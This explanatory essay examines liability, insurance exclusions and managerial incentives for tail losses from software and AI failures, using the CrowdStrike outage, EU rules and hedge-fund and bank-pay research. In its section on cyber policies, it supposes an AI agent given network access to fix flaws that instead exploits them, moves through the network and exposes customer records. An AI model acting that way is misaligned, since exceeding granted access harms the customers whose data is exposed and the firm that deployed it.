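CrowdStrike's financial reports, including its *Commitments and Contingencies*, show about $196 million in expenses linked to the outage by April 2026, after insurance. That is less than 4% of the losses Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500 alone, and much of it went to lawyers and other professionals. The total excludes the packages CrowdStrike offered customers to keep their business. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says its insurers will cover them in full.

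Customers didn't leave in large numbers either. CrowdStrike's revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier, and Delta was still using Falcon when the Georgia judge ruled. Most of CrowdStrike's customers sign contracts of one to three years that they can't cancel without cause, and changing security software across a large company is hard. Reputation therefore seems to have been a weaker check on CrowdStrike than one might expect after such a public failure.

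Still, the outage is weak evidence that the liability cap made CrowdStrike careless. A test on one computer costs almost nothing, so even a vendor that expected to pay only a few million dollars for a failure had good reason to run it. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike cut corners to work faster than its competitors, but a simple mistake would also explain the missing test. The outage is stronger evidence of who bears the loss, most of which stayed with customers and the public.

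### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will give some outsiders a stronger claim. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must write the rules into national law by the same date. Until a state does so, people there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

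The directive also helps victims prove their claims by letting courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or its link to the harm once the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can't use a contract to limit what they owe victims under these rules. A deployer normally isn't liable as a manufacturer, but it can be if it substantially modifies the system.

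Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't count by themselves. If the CrowdStrike outage happened again in Europe under these rules, Delta could not use them to claim, and most stranded passengers could not use them to recover their hotel bills.

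In the running example, the vendor's exposure to the $5 billion loss depends on the kind of harm. A vendor could be liable for nearly all of it if its medical system injured patients, but would be liable for almost none if its lending system wrongly refused thousands of mortgages.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over harm from AI, including claims against deployers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims still depend mainly on each country's liability law.

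### When a rejected applicant sues the vendor

US discrimination law lets some outsiders sue despite both the contract and the economic-loss rule. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday and was rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, because they had allegedly handed it part of their traditional job of screening applicants. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

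The Workday case matters for tail risk because it could combine many small claims that nobody would pursue alone. Employers' contracts with Workday can divide the cost between the companies but can't limit what the applicants recover. Employers also remain responsible for discrimination in their own hiring. But most software failures don't break discrimination law, so their victims have no comparable claim.

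### The case for limiting liability

Hyperdimensional argues that contracts are the best way for two companies to divide foreseeable risks. A vendor can't know what every customer will do with its product, and the same failure may cost a florist little and a hospital a great deal. If the vendor had to cover all losses at one price, the florist would help pay for the hospital's risk. If the contract caps the vendor's liability, customers with more at stake can negotiate a higher limit, buy insurance or keep a backup system. Hyperdimensional notes that cloud companies already agree to cover losses from many low-risk uses.

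The claim that unlimited liability would stop useful sales is less convincing in its simple form. The vendor in the running example would have to add $8.5 million a year to its price to cover the whole $5 billion loss, and that is the full social cost of automating with the safeguard. A deployer that saves $10 million after paying the original $2 million fee would still buy, while one that saves only $5 million would not, and society is better off without that second sale because its social cost exceeds the savings.

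Practical limits on vendors strengthen the argument. A vendor earning $2 million from each customer may be unable to pay for a $5 billion loss, and the same fault could harm hundreds of customers at once. The vendor also can't easily insure against such a loss. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million in cover, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Courts also make mistakes, and a vendor that expects to pay for harm it did not cause might stop serving worthwhile customers.

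This justifies a liability cap as a bargain between the companies that sign it. Delta could have asked for a higher limit, paid more for it or chosen another vendor, but its passengers had no part in those negotiations. CSIS describes a chain in which vendors' caps shift the remaining risk to deployers, who pass it on to consumers.

Hyperdimensional suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders in return for protecting AI companies from lawsuits. One reader replied that the essay had missed the main question of what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. This objection is strong because compensating outsiders would cost the companies signing the contract money, and neither has a reason to offer it. The essay does allow lawmakers to set minimum terms, but then outsiders' protection would come from the law rather than the bargain. It also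 concedes that its scheme would not suit catastrophic risks, which managers tend to disregard because the possible losses are so extreme.

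## Insurance exclusions for software and AI losses

A deployer that can't recover a loss from its vendor may still recover it from an insurer. Ordinary business policies have often covered losses from software, and lately from AI, mainly because nobody had thought to exclude them. But since January 2026, US insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from their general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the loss with the deployer, which ought to make it more careful. Whether it does depends on what the deployer was paying for the cover and whether it could bear the loss alone.

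### How a premium prices a risk

Suppose a firm with $10 billion buys full insurance against the $5 billion failure. If the premium follows the risk, the $6 million safeguard cuts the premium from $25 million a year to $2.5 million, so the firm has as much reason to buy the safeguard as if it expected to pay for the loss itself. The firm also pays the premium every year, while the disaster may not come for two centuries, so a manager who plans to leave in four years would notice the saving in the next budget.

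This works only if the insurer knows whether the firm has the safeguard. An insurer that can't tell has to charge everyone the same. That creates moral hazard, because installing the safeguard costs an insured firm $6 million and saves it nothing, so the firm leaves out a safeguard it would have bought without insurance. A single price also causes adverse selection, in which the safest customers leave. If half the firms have the safeguard, the average expected claim is $13.75 million a year. A protected firm, which expects to lose only $2.5 million, would rather go uninsured than pay that. Once the protected firms have left, the insurer has to charge $25 million.

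Silent cover is cover for a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes, and the premium doesn't reflect that risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Lockton Re, a broker quoted by CSIS, found that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks. Firms therefore lose little price information about these risks when insurers end silent cover. Ending it also stops a small subsidy from firms that use AI carefully to firms that don't, but it removes money that would have gone to victims.

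### What insurers did about computer losses

Insurers earlier restricted liability cover for computer data. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that Ingram Micro, a technology distributor, had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped programming from its computers. The following year the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording behind most US business policies, changed its general liability form to state that electronic data is not "tangible property". General liability insurance pays when a business damages other people's tangible property, so a contractor who destroyed a customer's server was still covered for the machine but not for the records stored on it. ISO added a separate exclusion for lost and corrupted data in 2004.

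Other kinds of policy went longer without mentioning cyberattacks. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The US government blamed Russia's military and put the total damage at about $10 billion. The drug maker Merck lost the use of some 40,000 computers and claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, which covered damage to data and software. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action".

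A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. It held that the war exclusion required some kind of military action and didn't apply to an attack through a civilian accounting program, even if a government had launched it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The insurers had taken on a very large cyber risk under policies whose war exclusion was written for conventional warfare.

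Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share large risks, had already begun in 2020 to phase in a requirement that policies state clearly whether they cover cyber losses. From March 2023 it required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or its ability to function. Each policy must also explain how the parties will establish who was behind an attack, and whether computers outside the affected country keep their cover. NotPetya badly disrupted Ukraine, so cover for a company in Merck's position today might depend on what its policy says about computers outside Ukraine. The company might also wait a long time to learn whether it was covered, since the US and British governments took eight months to blame Russia publicly.

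Insurers still cover ordinary hacks under the Lloyd's rules, but their customers now bear the tail risk of a rare attack big enough to hit many policyholders at once.

In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) sees insurers repeating with AI, on a faster timeline, the pattern they followed with cyber risk. In both cases, exclusions come first and specialist policies follow. But AI exclusions may leave a larger gap in coverage, because a company can say fairly easily whether it suffered a cyberattack, while AI may have played some part in almost anything its staff wrote or decided.

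### The AI exclusions of 2026

General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and a group of wrongs that includes libel and invasion of privacy. Three ISO forms exclude such harms when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 47 excludes all three kinds of harm, and CG 40 48 excludes only the libel-and-privacy group. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies that cover a firm's products and finished work.

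The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, with "the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly fits this definition. A credit model that produces only a score is harder to place, because the lender could argue that the score is a calculation rather than a response. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that no leading case has shown how courts will read the new exclusions. Her firm, Lathrop GPM, warns that a business may lose cover even if its use of an AI tool is incidental or another company supplied the tool.

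The ISO forms matter most for physical harm. General liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses, so a bank whose software wrongly refused thousands of mortgages would probably have had no claim under one anyway. The bank would instead turn to its professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in a firm's services, or to directors' and officers' insurance, which protects managers sued by investors or others over their decisions.

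The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for these policies. According to CSIS, it bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product or service that incorporates it. A firm could therefore lose its cover because of an allegation that turned out to be false. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion also applies to a firm's failure to spot AI-generated content from other people, and to its internal policies on AI. A company could lose cover for a lawsuit alleging that it poorly supervised a system built by someone else.

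Insurers need state regulators' approval for new policy wording in much of the US market, and regulators have seldom refused it. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays an April 2026 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. It names Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade group Big "I", gives a much lower figure. In it, presenters from Insuraviews put approvals at just over 41% and outright refusals at less than 1%. Requests still awaiting a decision could explain much of the difference between the two approval rates.

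### Forms on file and forms on policies

An insurer that files an exclusion gains the right to use it but may never do so. AIG, for example, filed one and told reporters that it had no current plans to apply it.

Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that an insurance marketplace called Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were in force. These numbers are easy to misread because one insurer that files in every state adds dozens of records without changing any policy, and a form in force is only one that the insurer may now attach to a policy.

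There is much less evidence about real policies. The broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. In its *Policyholder Playbook*, the law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from an actual policy that applies to any claim "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Nobody seems to have published the most important figure, the share of firms whose current policies contain an exclusion.

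Competition may keep that share down for a while. McMullin points out that a broad AI exclusion makes a policy less attractive to buyers, nearly all of whom now use AI somewhere, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Haynes Boone reminds its clients that they can negotiate the wording. Large firms with good brokers will probably negotiate better terms than small ones.

### Cyber policies and AI agents

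Cyber insurers have been slower to exclude AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. QBE, for example, still pays when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss without one. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws. If the agent exploits one of those flaws, moves through the network and exposes customer records, the result is much like a hack, but no outside attacker was involved and there may have been no unauthorized access. CSIS notes that coverage may depend on how a policy defines a "user". If a user has to be an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what the agent did.

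Some insurers are discussing two narrower exclusions, according to Claims Journal. One would exclude losses from the failure of a single AI model that many organizations share. Under the other, a costly decision by an AI agent would not count as a cyber loss if the agent was working as designed. Together, these would remove coverage for much of the tail risk of delegating decisions, since the worst failures are likely to be either widespread or the result of a system doing what its owner allowed. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting AI agent exclusions for its own forms.

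### Why insurers withdraw

Insurance depends on customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for up to $10 million each, and each firm has a 1-in-200 chance a year of an AI failure that uses up its limit. The insurer can expect five claims a year, costing $50 million. If the failures are independent, it will receive more than 12 claims only about once in 500 years, so $120 million will nearly always cover a year's claims.

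Now suppose all 1,000 firms rely on the same model, and only a fault in the model can cause a failure. Each firm still has a 1-in-200 chance of failing each year, and the insurer still expects to pay $50 million a year on average. But in 199 years out of 200 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it receives 1,000 claims and owes $10 billion.

An insurer has to charge more when failures coincide, even if the average loss is the same, because it needs more capital to cover claims and investors want a return on that capital. If they want 5% a year, the insurer must pay them $6 million on the $120 million it needs when failures are independent, and $500 million on the $10 billion it needs when they coincide. Adding expected claims brings the premium per firm to $56,000 in the first case and $550,000 in the second. Few firms would pay $550,000 a year to insure against an expected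 loss of $50,000.

Real dependence lies in between. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three developers' models account for more than 80% of deployments. If 800 of the 1,000 firms were split evenly among three models, a fault in one would still produce about 267 claims and cost $2.7 billion. Insurers normally pass on part of a loss this big to reinsurers, which insure insurers and spread risks across countries. Spreading earthquake risk across Japan and Canada works because earthquakes rarely hit both at once, but the same AI model runs in both countries, so one fault can cause losses in both.

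The 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed that ordinary software can also cause correlated losses, so correlation doesn't fully explain the AI exclusions. Insurers also have trouble assessing each customer's individual risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, assessed generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Five concern whether an insurer can calculate the risk: whether losses happen at random, how large they can get, how large they are on average, how often they occur, and how much more the customer knows than the insurer. The other four concern whether premiums and limits are acceptable to both sides and whether the cover is lawful and consistent with public policy.

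In their summary, Jia and colleagues single out three obstacles to insuring AI losses: the largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is too high, and insurers know too little about how their customers use and control AI. But according to the report, losses should become frequent enough for insurers to learn from within a few years. The report also finds that older kinds of AI, which perform narrow tasks such as classifying or predicting, are fairly insurable. Deployers still use such systems for many automated lending and screening decisions.

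Jia and colleagues call their own ratings subjective, which is understandable given the evidence on average losses. CSIS lists losses ranging from about 800 Canadian dollars for an Air Canada chatbot's mistake to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement, including a $25 million fraud in which criminals used AI to impersonate executives. An insurer would price fraud and copyright separately, as it does now, rather than pool these events.

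Insurers' lack of information about their customers seems to be the harder problem. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data", according to the survey, as quoted by CSIS. Only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey claimed to have a mature way of governing autonomous agents, though the gap between the two results proves little because the surveys asked different people different questions. Past claims may not help insurers much either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so claims from two years ago would involve much weaker systems.

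Lam makes the best case for the insurers' exclusions. An underwriter who can't exclude one unpredictable risk may refuse to insure the business at all, which would leave the firm without cover for fires and falls as well.

### Whether an exclusion makes a firm more careful

An exclusion should make a firm more careful if it moves a loss from the insurer to the firm. For the largest losses it moves nothing. With A and L again standing for the firm's assets and the loss, let I be the limit on its insurance. When the loss is larger than the limit, an insured firm pays

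min(A, L − I)

and after the exclusion it pays min(A, L). The two are equal whenever L is at least A + I, because the firm loses everything either way.

The table applies this to the hypothetical firm, which has $200 million, and supposes that it also had $100 million of silent cover.

| Loss | Firm pays with silent cover | Firm pays after the exclusion | Victims' unpaid loss with silent cover | Victims' unpaid loss after the exclusion |
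|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0 | $50 million | 0 | 0 |
| $250 million | $150 million | $200 million | 0 | $50 million |
| $5 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $4.7 billion | $4.8 billion |

With the exclusion, the firm must pay for all of a $50 million loss that its insurance used to cover, and its victims are no worse off. In a $5 billion disaster, the exclusion costs victims $100 million but doesn't change the firm's incentives, because the safeguard is still worth $0.9 million a year to it. Exclusions therefore encourage care mainly against losses that a firm could survive, and do the least to reduce tail risks.

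Even for a smaller loss, the firm has to know that its cover has gone before it will buy a safeguard. Suppose the $50 million loss has the same odds, and a safeguard with the same effect costs $150,000 a year. The safeguard prevents $225,000 of expected loss, so a firm that knows it is uninsured will buy it. A firm that thinks there is an even chance its old policy would still pay values the safeguard at only $112,500 and does not buy it.

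Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries, and more than 60% of those at medium-sized and large firms believed that their policies already covered generative AI. Many of them were probably right in early 2025, thanks to silent cover, but they may go on believing it after a renewal has narrowed their policies. The law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that insurers often narrow cover through revised definitions and base forms, without any clause headed "AI exclusion", so a firm may discover the change only when it makes a claim.

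Even a firm that reads its policy closely can't always tell whether a loss is covered because, as Fenwick points out, cover usually depends on how a plaintiff frames the lawsuit. The same faulty hiring tool might lead to a discrimination claim under one policy, a software-defect claim under another and a shareholder suit under a third, each with its own exclusions. The uncertainty is real, although Fenwick and Lathrop GPM both advise firms on such disputes and have some reason to stress the gaps.

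A firm that knows it is uninsured and has ample money to pay for losses may still do nothing, because the managers who decide expect to leave before anything fails. Berkley's exclusion could give those managers a personal reason to ask about safeguards. It removes cover from directors' and officers' insurance, which protects managers' own money, and they can be sued even after they leave. The effect is probably modest, since companies usually cover their directors' legal costs themselves, but it would be strongest where the company had gone bankrupt and could not pay those costs.

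Some large companies respond by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored this. A captive gives the group a reserve to pay claims from, but the group still bears the loss, so it keeps much more of its incentive to take care than it would with outside insurance.

The exclusions are too recent to show how firms respond. But states approved them at different times, and insurers are adding them to policies at different renewal dates. Researchers should eventually be able to compare similar firms that did and didn't lose coverage, much as Akey and Appel did with liability protection after the *Bestfoods* ruling.

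### Specialist AI policies

A small market now sells the cover that ordinary policies are dropping. The table draws on descriptions by CSIS and by Jia and colleagues.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Financial loss when a model performs worse than an agreed standard | Munich Re's experts examine the model first and base the price on its error rate |
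| Armilla AI | Legal costs and damages from AI errors, false output and regulatory breaches | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | AI-related losses | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium-sized and large deployers |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, misuse of others' material, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Addition to a cyber policy, only for firms that develop or run their own generative models |
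| PICC (China) | Claims that AI-generated content infringed copyright, portrait rights or reputation | Pilot scheme, and someone must make a formal claim during the policy period |

Munich Re's approach comes closest to putting a true price on risk, because a better model earns a lower premium. That approach is hard to extend to ordinary deployers, as AXA XL's condition shows. Most firms rent access to someone else's model, and AXA XL doesn't cover them. Unlike firms that run their own models, they can show an insurer little about how the model was trained and tested.

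Policy limits are also low relative to tail losses. A $50 million policy would pay 1% of the $5 billion loss. The insurer would expect to pay $250,000 a year without the safeguard and $25,000 with it, so it could offer a discount of at most $225,000 for installing the safeguard, which is too little to persuade a firm to spend $6 million. A premium discount could cover the whole cost only if the policy paid at least $1.33 billion.

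*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that total cover in the billions is achievable for AI agents by 2030, provided that insurers pool their data and agree on standards. Its lead author, Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from such a market. However, the paper advises insurers to exclude losses that they can't yet insure, such as those from a failure at the developer of the underlying model. A deployer with a generous AI policy could therefore have no cover for a failure that affects all of that developer's customers at once.

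### Useful automation that may not happen

CSIS is more worried that exclusions will stop firms from using AI than that they will leave victims unpaid. Businesses routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that can't prove they have insurance, so a small company without AI cover might lose customers however safe its product is. Demand for cover looks strong. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, more than 90% of respondents saw a need for it, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for their insurance to get it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness surprisingly high and advise caution. Interest was greatest among firms that used AI most or had already suffered severe failures, which suggests adverse selection.

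It is harder to show that missing cover has slowed firms down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which some 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their AI projects over possible errors and malfunctions. But slowing down may be the right response to a system that makes mistakes. The same report puts the potential cost to the US economy at $200 billion over ten years. That figure is a rough guess, because the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company produced it by changing one input in an International Monetary Fund forecast without having the full model. Corporate spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, but most firms probably still had silent cover then, so this growth doesn't show how they will behave without it.

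The running example suggests that a lack of affordable insurance would deter wealthier firms more than poorer ones. A firm with $10 billion that buys the safeguard gains an average of $1.5 million a year from automating, but has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of losing $5 billion. Cautious owners might well refuse that gamble uninsured and accept it with full cover. After paying for the safeguard, they would have $4 million of the $10 million saving left for a premium. Expected claims are $2.5 million, so if the insurer added more than 60% for its costs and uncertainty, the project would end and society would lose a worthwhile system. The firm with $200 million would still automate, with neither the safeguard nor insurance.

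## Bonuses paid before the failure arrives

A firm with $10 billion, no insurance and full liability ought to buy the safeguard, which costs $6 million a year and saves its owners $22.5 million in expected losses. But the owners of a large company seldom choose its software. They hire managers to do that, and often pay them bonuses for results that come long before a rare failure. A manager can therefore gain from a risk that is bad for both the owners and outsiders.

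### What the safeguard costs the manager

Suppose the manager in charge stays for three years and earns a yearly bonus of 5% of the net saving from automation. Without the safeguard, the firm saves $10 million a year and the manager earns $500,000. With it, the net saving is $4 million and the bonus is $200,000. Over three years the safeguard costs the manager $900,000, although its net value to the owners is $49.5 million.

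The manager has a 98.5% chance (0.995³) of leaving before the system fails. If it fails sooner, the firm could take back every bonus, which is called clawback. But the manager has only a 1.5% chance of losing at most $1.5 million in bonuses, so the threat of clawback costs about $22,000 on average, far too little to outweigh $900,000.

Managers, like firms, can be judgment-proof. The safeguard lowers the chance of a failure during those three years by 1.34 percentage points. A manager who considers only averages would give up $900,000 for that reduction only if a failure would cost the manager personally about $67 million, and few managers have that much to lose.

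The firm could instead change what the bonus measures. If it subtracted expected losses from the saving, the result would be −$15 million a year without the safeguard and +$1.5 million with it. The manager would then earn $75,000 a year with the safeguard and nothing without it. A fair insurance premium would have the same effect, although Trout notes that underwriters face a similar temptation to sell policies now and leave the losses to their successors. Both methods require someone to know the odds of failure and whether the safeguard is in place.

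### Why good results can hide a tail risk

Owners who can't see whether the safeguard is in place have to judge managers by results. One manager might save $6 million a year by designing a better system, and another might save the same amount by leaving out the safeguard. The second manager would have a 95% chance of going ten years without a failure.

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) worked out how far a manager can exploit this problem. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that often keep their strategies secret. In the model, a manager with no skill matches the track record of a skilled one by selling what amounts to insurance against unlikely events.

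Suppose the fund has $100 million in safe bonds and the manager wants to beat the bonds' return by 10%. The manager sells options that will cost the fund $110 million if some unlikely event happens and nothing otherwise. The event has at most about a 1-in-11 chance, so buyers pay $10 million for the options. The fund now holds $110 million. If the event doesn't happen, the manager reports an excess return of 10%, and if it does, the fund loses everything. In general, a manager can multiply the fund by x with a probability of at least 1/x.

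A manager who repeats the trick every year has a 38.6% chance (1.1⁻¹⁰) of lasting ten years. Until the fund collapses, its record is identical to that of a manager who really does beat bonds by 10% a year. Many hedge funds charge 2% of the fund's value each year plus 20% of any excess return. On those terms, the unskilled manager can expect more than $40 million in fees over the decade, while investors would have done better on average by buying the bonds. Foster and Young point out that investors fare just as badly with a manager who sincerely mistakes a run of luck for skill.

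Paying the 20% bonus only at the end of the ten years barely reduces the manager's expected pay. The manager then has a 38.6% chance of collecting about $43 million, so the expected bonus is $16.7 million. (Foster and Young give $43.3 million as the expected bonus, but their formula yields that amount only if the fund survives.) With the yearly 2% fees, the manager's expected total is about $41 million before discounting, compared with $42 million under yearly bonuses. The fund grows so fast while it survives that the larger final bonus makes up for the greater chance of never receiving it.

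Making the manager invest in the fund doesn't help either. Selling the options at a fair price doesn't change the average value of the manager's own stake, so the fees are still pure gain.

Penalties look more promising, but they run into a different difficulty. Suppose the manager must leave a deposit D, which investors keep if the fund collapses. Let F be the fee for success and X the factor by which excess returns are meant to multiply the fund. An unskilled manager succeeds with probability 1/X, and so takes the job if

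F/X − D × (1 − 1/X) > 0, which is the same as F > D × (X − 1).

A skilled manager never loses the deposit, but could have multiplied that money by X instead of leaving it idle. They therefore give up D × (X − 1), and take the job only if F is larger than that. The unskilled manager's condition is the same, so any deposit that keeps out the unskilled also keeps out the skilled.

These results assume patient managers who care only about averages. A manager who dislikes risk or wants a long career might not cheat, although Foster and Young reply that a cautious cheat could spread the risk over several funds. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, find that impatient managers are more likely to take hidden tail risks, and they propose contracts that adjust the pay dates according to the manager's cumulative performance. *Are fund managers incentivised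 to ignore stock market jumps* finds that bonuses can lead managers to disregard sudden falls in share prices, especially managers who expect to stay only a few years. It suggests that regulators consider making managers pay investors after very poor years.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that deferral and clawback won't stop managers from gaming their fees unless investors can also see what the managers are doing, because no pay scheme can separate the skilled from the unskilled by returns alone. A company that uses automated systems is in a better position than a hedge fund's clients, because its board can send someone to check whether a safeguard exists, while a fund has reasons to hide its trades.

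### What the financial crisis revealed about pay

When the US investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, their top executives lost fortunes on paper. The Bear Stearns chairman's shares were worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007 and $61 million when the bank was sold to JPMorgan. Many commentators inferred that the executives had failed to see the danger, since nobody would knowingly take such a risk with their own money.

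Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked this account against the banks' official filings. They followed the same five executives at each bank from 2000 to 2008 and added up how much money they had taken out before the banks failed.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings at the start | About $800 million | About $600 million |
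| Cash bonuses | More than $300 million | More than $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options | About $1.1 billion | About $850 million |
| Total taken out | About $1.4 billion | About $1 billion |

Neither bank clawed back any bonuses. Executives at both banks made large net gains, while shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their investment. The totals are probably too low, because Bebchuk and colleagues generally counted pay as zero in years when a bank didn't have to disclose it.

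These figures show that the executives could profit from short-term results that later reversed, but not that this was why the banks took risks. The executives kept large holdings to the end, which suggests that they did not expect the collapse, as Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge. A sample of two failed banks also can't show whether similar pay was just as common at banks that survived.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, made that comparison for 95 US banks and other financial firms. They measured how strongly each chief executive's wealth depended on the share price at the end of 2006, then followed the firms through 2008. Firms whose chief executives had more at stake did worse, with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower for each increase of one standard deviation in the stake. If short-sighted managers had caused the damage, those firms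 should have done better.

Larger cash bonuses and option awards were not associated with worse results. Chief executives also did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis, although the typical one held stock and options worth more than eight times their yearly pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that chief executives probably took risks they thought shareholders would welcome.

Shareholders who can walk away from large losses, or who expect a government rescue, may want managers to take tail risks at outsiders' expense. Suppose the manager in the running example owns 1% of the firm with $200 million. As an owner, the manager bears $60,000 a year of the safeguard's cost and avoids only $9,000 in expected losses, so the shares are another reason to leave it out. At the fully liable firm with $10 billion, shares do encourage care, but the manager would need to own about 1.8% of the company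 for that incentive to outweigh the lost bonus. The typical chief executive in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample owned 0.4%, or 1% including exercisable options.

Smaller banks may be different. Takei (2022), in *Bank CEO Compensation to Enhance Stability*, collected data on chief executives' contracts at small and medium-sized US banks and found that bonuses and stock options helped explain which banks performed poorly or failed in the crisis. The evidence from the crisis is therefore inconclusive on whether bonuses made banks reckless. Most of the losses also came from loans and investments, and pay may affect these differently from losses caused by failures of software or staff.

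#### Pay and failures of control

Operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events such as fraud, are closer to the losses that automation can cause. Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2011), in *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions*, studied publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2005 and traced most of them to a breakdown of internal control. Chief executives of firms with losses tended to have larger option holdings and larger bonuses relative to salary.

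An earlier version of the paper, *The Determinants of Operational Risk in Financial Institutions* (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2009), described 925 loss events at 176 firms. Its test of pay compared 533 yearly records from firms that had suffered losses with 1,527 from firms that had not. Long-term incentive plans, which should have encouraged care, were not significantly linked to losses.

This is some of the most relevant evidence on pay and automated failures, but it is only correlational. Large and complex firms suffer more losses and may pay their executives differently. The press and the courts are also more likely to notice a loss at a well-known bank.

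Studies of share vesting, when executives become free to sell shares they have been granted, come closer to isolating the effect of timing. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that US companies held back investment when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest. Because the companies had granted those shares years earlier, their prospects at the time of vesting are unlikely to explain the pattern. Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner found that investment also fell when companies brought vesting dates forward in response to a change in accounting rules. Like research, a safeguard costs money now, and any benefit comes later. Managers could plausibly cut both for the same reason, although these studies covered investment, not safety.

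### Deferral and clawback

A firm that defers a bonus pays it years after the manager earns it, so that it can cancel the bonus if something goes wrong in the meantime. Like clawback, deferral extends the period in which the manager has something to lose, but a very rare failure may still come after that period ends.

Suppose the firm could claw back all of the manager's bonuses for ten years after the manager leaves, or thirteen years in total. The unprotected system has a 6.3% chance of failing in that time, so the manager's expected loss is about $95,000. That is four times as much as before, but only about a tenth of what the safeguard costs. For clawback alone to change the manager's decision, it would have to last about 200 years.

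#### Britain's shorter wait

Regulators around the world introduced rules deferring bankers' bonuses after the 2008 crisis, and Britain's were among the strictest. Britain relaxed its rules in October 2025. Some senior bankers had faced a seven-year deferral, then up to another year before they could sell any shares in the bonus. *PS21/25* (2025), a policy statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's main banking regulator, cut the minimum deferral to four years for everyone whose work can expose a bank to serious risk.

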